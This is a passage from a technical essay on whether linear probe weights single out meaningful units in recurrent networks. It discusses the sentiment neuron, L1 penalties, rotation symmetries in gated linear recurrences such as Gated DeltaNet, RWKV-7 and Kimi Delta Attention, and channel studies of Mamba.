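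Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Their results held in four more networks trained from different random starts. The network's input encoder consists of two linear layers in a row and so has no privileged basis. They therefore multiplied its weight matrices together with the gate weights that follow and interpreted the product rather than the encoder's single channels.

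Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to move along a track and stop at a reward. Sometimes there was no visible cue, so the network had to work out its position from its speed. Most units responded to a mixture of variables such as position and speed. The first two principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, were enough to decode position accurately.

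A unit's loading on a principal component is, like a probe weight, a coefficient in a weighted sum of units. Hawes and Nolan found that loadings alone did not identify the most influential units. They could predictably shift where the network stopped by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units if they chose them by their measured effect on behavior, but they needed larger groups if they chose them by their loadings.

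## The sentiment neuron: a unit picked out by a sparse probe

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known single unit in a recurrent language model with a probe that favours using few units. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. One of the network's units separates positive from negative film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together.

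The network is a single-layer multiplicative LSTM. At each step, it multiplies a transformed copy of the old hidden vector, unit by unit, by a vector computed from the current byte. The product replaces h_{t-1} in the LSTM equations. Each cell still has its own forget gate, so the earlier argument that gates fix the unit axes still applies. The training data contained 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, and one pass through it took a month on four GPUs.

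Radford and colleagues then ran the network over labelled reviews, passed the final cell values through tanh, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label. They used an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when they had very few labels. They write in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that they noticed the probe "used surprisingly few of the learned units", which led them to the sentiment unit.

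The unit's final values on IMDB film reviews form two well-separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all the units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this one unit holds almost all the information the model retains about sentiment.

They also overwrote the unit while the model generated text. With the unit fixed at 1, the model wrote positive reviews, such as "Best hammock ever!", and with it fixed at −1, the model wrote complaints. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Overwriting the unit gives direct evidence that it affects the output, which a probe weight can't provide. But they printed samples rather than a success rate, and didn't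 compare the effect with overwriting other units.

### What the L1 penalty does to the weights

An L1 probe minimises its prediction error plus λ(|w_1| + … + |w_d|). The weight vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, while its 45-degree rotation, (0.71, 0.71), has an L1 norm of 1.41. A ridge penalty is the same for both. So the L1 penalty favours the unit axes whatever the data. This effect is much stronger with 4,096 units, where a weight vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies on one unit, but about 51 if it points in a random direction.

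The L1 penalty can make a property look more closely aligned with a unit than it is. Suppose two uncorrelated units have mean zero and variance 1, and the property's direction is 10 degrees from the first unit's axis. Ordinary least squares gives weights of 0.98 and 0.17. If the probe instead minimises half the mean squared error plus the L1 penalty, each weight shrinks by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.78 and 0, so the probe ignores the second unit even though it also carries information about the property.

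An L1 penalty can also hide redundant units. When two units carry the same signal, as in the earlier example, a lightly penalised L1 probe gives all the weight to the one with the larger scale, even if the difference is slight. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated inputs among the cases where the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) may give unsatisfactory results. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean a unit lacks the information. Radford and colleagues don't mention standardising the units, so the penalty would also have favoured units that vary a lot, as the sentiment unit probably does.

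But the penalty can't make one unit predict well. If 4,096 uncorrelated units shared a property equally, each would have a correlation of only 1/64 with it, too weak to be much use alone. The 92.30% accuracy comes from a threshold on the unit's own values, so the penalty helped to find the unit but didn't produce its accuracy. Searching through 4,096 units doesn't explain the accuracy either. The best of 4,096 uninformative units, chosen and scored on the same 1,000 test reviews, would typically be only about 56% accurate.

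This kind of search doesn't always lead to one unit. A University of Freiburg project, *concept neurons*, used logistic regression to look for parts of speech in an LSTM's cells. It could identify some parts of speech from a single unit but needed several units for others.

We can also check the penalty's influence by selecting the unit with a different method. *A is for Absorption* (2024) does this for a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. It compares two ways of choosing a feature, by the largest positive weight in an L1 probe and by the direction that best matches an ordinary logistic probe. The results were nearly identical, so the penalty made little difference to the choice in that case.

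### Why L1 can learn from fewer labels

Ng proves a lower bound for rotationally invariant methods, such as logistic regression with an L2 penalty. For any number of inputs n, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs on the order of n/ε training examples to reliably reach an error rate of ε.

The proof starts from the known result that, for some distribution of inputs and some true direction, any method of learning a linear classifier needs on the order of n/ε examples. Ng rotates this hard problem until the true direction lies along the first input. A rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it still needs as many examples, even though only one input now matters.

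Ng proves that for L1-penalised logistic regression, a number of examples proportional to log n is enough if a few inputs suffice for good predictions. The constant depends on how many inputs matter, how large their weights are and how accurate the classifier has to be. Going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies the lower bound for invariant methods by 1,000, but only doubles log n. In his simulations with 100 examples, L1 had a very low error rate with 1,000 inputs when only one mattered. It also did better than L2 when three inputs mattered, or when each input's weight was half the previous one's.

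L1's advantage depends on the choice of axes. After a random rotation, nearly every coordinate contains some of the signal, so Ng's guarantee for L1 becomes weak. L1's better performance with few labels is therefore a useful clue about how the network represents sentiment, as Radford and colleagues pointed out. According to OpenAI, the L1 probe needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier system trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the best.

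An L1 penalty produces zero weights in almost any set of axes, but it should improve accuracy over L2 only when a few of those axes carry most of the signal. The L1 probe's higher accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that sentiment aligns with individual units than its small number of nonzero weights is. This evidence is still indirect, because Ng's lower bound on the number of examples an L2 probe needs applies to the worst case, and the probe may need far fewer on real hidden states.

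### Refitting after random rotations

A direct test would compare L1 probes on the stored units with L1 probes on randomly rotated copies of the same recordings. An L1 probe needs refitting after each rotation because its solution, unlike a ridge probe's, does not rotate with the data.

The analyst would first standardise the stored units, then fit L1 probes with a range of penalties and note how many units each one uses. Refitting each probe with no penalty, using only the units it selected, removes the shrinkage, which would otherwise differ between probes. The analyst would then multiply the standardised states by a random orthogonal matrix and repeat the procedure without standardising again, doing this for many such matrices.

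The comparison should use probes with the same number of coordinates, such as 1, 10 or 100, and test reviews not used for fitting. Comparing probes with the same λ would penalize the rotated axes more heavily, because the same direction usually has a larger L1 norm there. If one stored unit predicts sentiment much better than the best rotated coordinate, the network has aligned sentiment with that unit. If the original and rotated axes do equally well at every level of sparsity, the weights are sparse only because of the probe's L1 penalty.

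Nobody seems to have published this control for the sentiment network, although Radford and colleagues released its trained parameters. A rough calculation gives an estimate of the result. After standardising, a random axis's correlation with the sentiment unit averages about zero. Its standard deviation is roughly the root mean square of the unit's correlations with all 4,096 stored units, including itself. If the unit is uncorrelated with the others, the standard deviation is 1/64, and the best of 4,096 random axes reaches a correlation of about 0.06. If a typical correlation is 0.1, the best axis reaches about 0.4.

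Suppose the sentiment unit takes two equally common values and the rest of each rotated coordinate is Gaussian noise. The best rotated coordinate would then agree with the unit on about 52% of reviews in the first case and 65% in the second. Both are far below 92%, so the stored axes would probably do much better than the rotated ones, unless sentiment is strongly correlated across a large share of the units.

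The control matters because a network can represent sentiment compactly without using a single unit for it. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of newer language models, and that intervening on it affects the models' behavior. Such a direction can still be found after any rotation of the recordings, whereas the claim about the sentiment neuron is that the direction lies along a single hidden unit.

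### The unit in retrained networks

Researchers at NVIDIA trained the network again. An early description of their code, *sentiment discovery*, gives results for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The L1 probe used 107 units and reached 91.27% on the test set, while its top unit alone reached 86.71%. That unit is number 1285, whereas OpenAI's is number 2388. According to the description, training sometimes produces a unit that goes up with positive sentiment and sometimes one that goes up with negative sentiment. Such differences in number and sign are expected if reordering units and flipping their signs makes no difference to an LSTM.

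Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, also retrained the network and found one unit whose weight stood out, again with the opposite sign to OpenAI's. Such a unit is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Radford and colleagues suggest that the elementwise gates may encourage sentiment to align with a single unit. They also trained with Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of axes, so the optimizer could be responsible too. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

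### What remains without the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest used OpenAI's weights to test how much a probe depends on the sentiment unit. They trained one probe on all the units, one on all the others and one on the sentiment unit alone. Here are their accuracies, in percent:

| Units the probe could use | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
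| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing that unit lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on three datasets and raised it slightly on SST. If sentiment were located only in that unit, accuracy would have fallen to chance. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the unit may hinder the classifier on SST, but the difference is about two test sentences.

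The single unit also does less well on the shorter texts than on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues based their claim on. A probe restricted to the sentiment unit makes 11% more errors than the full probe on IMDB, but 24% to 39% more on the other three datasets. The phrase "almost all the information" fairly describes the IMDB result but overstates the other three.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 probes on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most did better than the sentiment unit alone. Only about 24 of these sets should include the sentiment unit by chance, so other units must also carry plenty of sentiment information. But each of these probes had 100 weights to fit instead of one, so the comparison isn't at equal sparsity, and the sentiment unit could still be unusually informative.

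Their test of each unit separately is a fairer comparison. Most units predicted sentiment poorly, but a few rivalled the sentiment unit. The L1 probe's much larger weight on the sentiment unit therefore makes it look more exceptional than it is.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the probe's inputs. The network still used it while processing each review, so other units could have received sentiment information from it through the recurrent weights. Their results show that the final state encodes sentiment redundantly, but not whether the network could compute sentiment without the unit. To test that, one would fix the unit at zero or at its average value while the network processes each review, then train a new probe on the remaining units. Neither they nor Radford and colleagues report doing this.

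The final state also depends heavily on the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment rather than the sentiment of the whole review.

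Probes on each unit's average value over the whole text were far less sensitive to the added words than probes on final states. They still classified 89.13% of SST sentences correctly with "Wonderful" added at the end. They also gave large weights to more units, so how concentrated the weights are depends partly on whether the probe uses final or average values.

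## Gated linear recurrences in current language models

The sentiment network carries vectors from step to step, but many recurrent layers in current language models carry a matrix. Such a layer computes three vectors from every token: a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t. It writes the value into the matrix under the key and reads the matrix with the query:

S_t = S_{t-1} diag(a_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

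o_t = S_t q_t

Here S_t is the hidden state, and o_t is the output. The matrix v_t k_tᵀ contains every product of a value coordinate and a key coordinate. If the state holds a single key-value pair, the output is v(k·q), the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. Each column of S corresponds to one key coordinate, or key channel, and diag(a_t) multiplies each column by its own decay, a number between 0 and 1. A layer usually runs several such memories, called heads, in parallel.

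A unit is now one entry of the state matrix S, so a probe's weights form a matrix P of the same shape. The probe's prediction is the sum of the products P_ij S_ij. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 64 × 64 state for each head, so a probe has 4,096 weights per head.

### One decay for the whole state

Suppose all entries of a_t are equal. Writing out the recurrence from an empty state gives

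o_t = Σ_i c_i v_i (k_i·q_t),

where c_i is the total decay since step i. Keys and queries appear only in dot products, so replacing every k by Qk and every q by Qq changes no output. The state becomes SQᵀ and the probe's weights become PQᵀ. A probe with all its weight in column 1 can therefore turn into one that uses every column, while the layer computes exactly what it did before. As far as the recurrence is concerned, a single key channel has no fixed meaning.

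Some properties of such a probe are still meaningful, because rotations don't change the singular values of P, the factors by which P stretches vectors in different directions. If only one singular value is nonzero, P = uwᵀ, and the probe's prediction is uᵀSw, the amount of value direction u stored under key direction w. That description holds in any rotated coordinates.

In Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, the state also has a single decay α_t, but the layer erases part of what it has stored under a key before writing there again:

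S_t = α_t S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The number β_t sets how much of the old value the update replaces. This update is called the delta rule, and the design is called Gated DeltaNet. Rotations are still harmless, because (Qk)(Qk)ᵀ = QkkᵀQᵀ. Without the delta rule, any invertible change of the keys would also work, provided the queries changed to compensate. But the delta rule uses the same key to look up the old value and to write the new one, so if the keys span the whole space, only rotations work.

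### One decay per channel

Rotating the keys and queries together changes the output if the key channels decay by different amounts. Suppose the first channel has kept 0.9 of its contents and the second has kept 0.1, and the stored key and the query are both (1, 0). The layer retrieves 0.9 of the value. Rotating the key and query by 45 degrees makes both (0.71, 0.71), and the layer then retrieves 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of the value.

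When the decays vary independently, reordering and rescaling the key channels are the only changes of basis that keep the recurrence in the same form, by the same argument as for LSTM forget gates. The argument is simpler here than for a GRU because the gates depend on the layer's input but not on its previous state.

In this basic recurrence, multiplying a key coordinate by any nonzero number, such as −10, and dividing the matching query coordinate by the same number doesn't change the output. Their product stays the same, and there is no tanh to restrict the rescaling. So a column has a fixed axis but no fixed scale or sign. Adding the delta rule fixes the scale but not the sign, so only signed permutations remain possible, as in a plain tanh network.

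All entries in a column share one decay, so the recurrence allows any rotation of the values (the rows) even when it fixes the key axes. Mamba is an exception because every entry of its state has its own decay.

Peng and colleagues compare the update rules of many recurrent language models, including every design in the table below except Kimi Delta Attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear*. It gives Gated DeltaNet a separate decay for each key channel.

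| Design | What one decay value multiplies | Does the recurrence allow rotated keys and queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | A head's whole state | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | A head's whole state | Yes |
| Mamba | One entry of the state | No |
| Gated linear attention, RWKV-6 | One key channel | No |
| RWKV-7 | One key channel | No |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One key channel | No |

Large language models also use channelwise decay. Zhang and colleagues trained a 48-billion-parameter model that alternates three Kimi Delta Attention layers with one full attention layer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists the same mechanism among the components of the much larger Kimi K3.

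A model may not learn different decays even if its architecture permits them. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that Kimi Delta Attention reduces to Gated DeltaNet's form of forgetting if all the decays are equal. There is some evidence that models benefit from the extra freedom. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares scalar and channelwise versions of two gates in models with 340 million parameters, and the version with both gates channelwise had the lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error). This gives some reason to expect channels to have different timescales, but it doesn't suggest that their contents will be recognisable.

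### What happens before and after the state

In Gated DeltaNet, keys and queries pass through a linear projection, a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, an elementwise SiLU and a normalisation to length 1 before they reach the recurrence. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by the logistic function of z. No learned matrix stands between the SiLU and the state, so a rotation of the keys can only be absorbed into the weights before the SiLU, which generally changes what the layer computes.

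For example, let the inputs to the SiLU be (2, −2) for a key and (2, 2) for a query. After the SiLU and normalisation, the key is (0.99, −0.13) and the query is (0.71, 0.71), so the query retrieves 0.61 of the value. If the weights first rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, the inputs become (2.83, 0) and (0, 2.83). The key and query are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query retrieves nothing.

By Godfrey and colleagues' test, SiLU allows at most reordering and rescaling of the coordinates, and it also rules out rescaling. Even sign flips are ruled out, because SiLU has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.28. So the activation function, rather than the memory, fixes Gated DeltaNet's key axes. The value axes are fixed too, because the values pass through a SiLU before entering the memory and a gate multiplies each coordinate of the output.

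How to interpret a probe weight still depends on what makes the columns privileged. Unlike an LSTM's forget gates, Gated DeltaNet's decay can't make one column last longer than another, and the delta rule erases along the directions of later keys, which may involve many columns. It would therefore be odd to call a single column this layer's long-term memory just because its probe weight is large.

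RWKV-7 is nearly the reverse case. Its keys and queries are linear functions of its input, with no activation function before the state. Channel-by-channel multiplications fix the key axes. Each channel has its own decay, which can range from 0.55 to 1, and its own replacement rate. The layer also multiplies each key coordinate by a learned number to get the key used for erasing. Peng and colleagues report that these numbers run from about −5.3 to 9.4, so some channels affect what the layer erases far more than others.

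In RWKV-7, a column can keep its contents longer than its neighbours, which makes it a better candidate for unit-aligned storage, though training may not produce such storage.

### Rotations that engineers can and can't absorb

People who compress these models have had to work out which rotations leave the model's output unchanged. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. If one channel ranges from −100 to 100 and shares a scale with the others, the available values are about 0.8 apart, so every value in a channel that stays within 0.3 of zero is rounded to zero.

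A common remedy is to rotate the activations with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√m or −1/√m for m channels. If one of 64 channels holds 100 and the rest hold 0, every channel holds 12.5 or −12.5 after the rotation. Multiplying the inverse rotation into the next weight matrix leaves the network's function unchanged before rounding. Ideally, the rotation itself is multiplied into the preceding weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

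Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Mamba in *MambaQuant*. They could merge rotations into the weights at the connections between blocks, where Elhage and colleagues could also rotate a transformer without harm. At two other places, they had to apply the rotation while the model was running. One is just after the output gate, where an elementwise product prevents this merging. The other is the output of the scan, the operation that computes the recurrent states.

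The symmetry argument predicts this, because a rotation can't be absorbed into earlier weights when separate gates or decays come between. Xu and colleagues, who were discussing rescaling rather than rotation at that point, attribute their difficulties to the SiLU and "the complex loop structure" of the scan.

Rescaling follows the same pattern. They divided each channel by its own factor to even out the channels before rotating. Multiplying by a positive factor commutes with a ReLU but not with the SiLU in the output gate, so they replaced the SiLU with x·σ(sx), where s is the factor and σ is the logistic function. Rescaling inside the recurrence required no new function. They absorbed the factors into the weights that produce Mamba's counterparts of keys and queries, with a correction at the first token.

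Here are the accuracies, in percent, with 8-bit weights and activations. QuaRot is a rotation method developed for transformers, and Vim-T is a small Mamba-based image classifier, tested here in its fine-tuned version.

| Model | 16-bit original | Simple rounding | QuaRot | MambaQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-T | 78.3 | 32.4 | 57.4 | 77.8 |
| Mamba, 790 million parameters | 54.8 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
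| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 62.2 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 62.1 |

QuaRot's losses on Mamba come from rounding rather than from the rotations, because an inverse cancels each rotation. The evidence about symmetry comes from where Xu and colleagues could and couldn't merge a rotation.

### Outlier channels and unit scale

Mamba's outlier channels are a current example of units with unequal scales. Xu and colleagues plot these channels but don't tabulate their sizes, so the most usable figure is still the six standard deviations in *Mamba-PTQ*. As in a ReLU network, standardised probe weights are a better guide here than raw ones.

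According to Xu and colleagues, the scan itself amplifies differences between channels. Decay can produce this effect. If a channel with decay a receives independent writes with mean zero and variance 1, its standard deviation settles at 1/√(1 − a²), which is 7.1 for a decay of 0.99 and 1.2 for a decay of 0.5. Two channels with equally large inputs can therefore differ sixfold in scale only because one decays more slowly. When both carry the same signal, a lightly penalised ridge probe on raw states will put more weight on the slower-decaying one.

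Xu and colleagues also found that a Hadamard rotation doesn't make the channels' variances equal. Two channels with variances 9 and 1 get variances of 5 and 5 if they are uncorrelated, but 7 and 3 if their covariance is 2. They therefore rotate to the principal components first, which removes the correlations, and then apply the Hadamard matrix, which gives every channel the same variance.

In the ablation on Vim-T, this two-step rotation reached 47.7%, compared with 33.9% for the plain Hadamard rotation. The same states can have very unequal or exactly equal unit scales depending on the rotation, so someone reading probe weights cannot take equal scales as evidence of having found the network's own axes.

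### Studies of single channels

Few researchers have examined single channels of these states, and no published study appears to have fitted linear probes to the matrix state of Gated DeltaNet, RWKV-7 or Kimi Delta Attention and compared the weights with a rotated baseline. The closest work is on Mamba, and most of it examines gates or whole states.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, asked whether the units a probe picks out are the ones the model uses. They studied Mamba's Δ gate, which sets how strongly each token writes into the state. In Mamba every channel has its own Δ, while in Mamba-2 all channels in a head share one. The gate responds unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker.

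Their probe is simpler than a linear classifier. It takes a unit's average gate input on one class of token, subtracts the unit's average on a reference set, and selects the unit if the difference is above 0.5 for that class alone. For the opening marker, it selected 19.4% to 29.4% of channels in Mamba models of different sizes and 4.9% to 8.2% of heads in Mamba-2.

Jiang and Zhang then silenced the selected units by setting their output gates to zero and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the marker. In the smallest Mamba model, silencing the selected channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than silencing random sets of the same size. (Each added nat of loss divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7.) In the largest, the difference was 2.13 nats. On a second collection of texts, the differences were 3.76 and 1.64 nats. So in Mamba, where each channel has its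 own gate, the channels selected with the probe affect the model's predictions more than random channels do.

The results for Mamba-2 were less clear. Another set of heads, chosen by raw activation, shared only 13 of 254 heads with the probe's set and had at least as large an effect. Altering the input-dependent part of Δ, which the probe reads, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Without the selected heads, the model's success at retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text fell from 30 out of 30 to zero. The heads clearly matter, but mostly for some reason other than the input-dependent part of Δ.

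Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing Δ forces each head to handle several kinds of boundary at once. Their results fit this explanation, though Mamba and Mamba-2 also differ in other ways. Their study does not test the axes inside a head, because a Mamba-2 head is a whole block of the state, and rotating its key channels would not change which head it is.

Mamba's architecture singles out individual entries of the state, but in one small setting the readable structure lay along learned directions that combine those entries. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes models trained to recall which value followed which key earlier in a sequence. The raw state showed no clear pattern, but after projection into vocabulary space, with one row and one column per token, it closely resembled a table of the stored pairs.

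*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compares reading intermediate results from the recurrent state with reading them from the residual stream. The best readout from the state did better on five of six task families in Mamba and on all six in Mamba-2. One control shuffles the state's coordinates before applying the readout. This tests whether the readout depends on the right coordinates, but not whether variables align with single units, because a fixed readout would fail on shuffled coordinates even if every variable were spread evenly over the whole state.

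Raw states can also be hard to probe. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested four ways of extracting features from a frozen Mamba model on five benchmarks. The model's token outputs were severely anisotropic, meaning they pointed mostly in a few shared directions. Using the raw state without dividing the text into patches led to what the paper calls complete representational collapse. In such a case, diffuse or unstable probe weights may reflect the conditioning of the data more than where the model stores information.

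Kimi Delta Attention is a good candidate for the missing experiment because Zhang and colleagues also trained a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with the same recipe and number of parameters. The two designs treat keys, queries and values in much the same way before the state. The main difference is that Gated DeltaNet has one decay per head, while Kimi Delta Attention has one per key channel. If separate decays push features onto single channels, probe weights should be more concentrated on a few columns in the Kimi model than in the Gated DeltaNet model, with each measured relative to its own rotated baseline.
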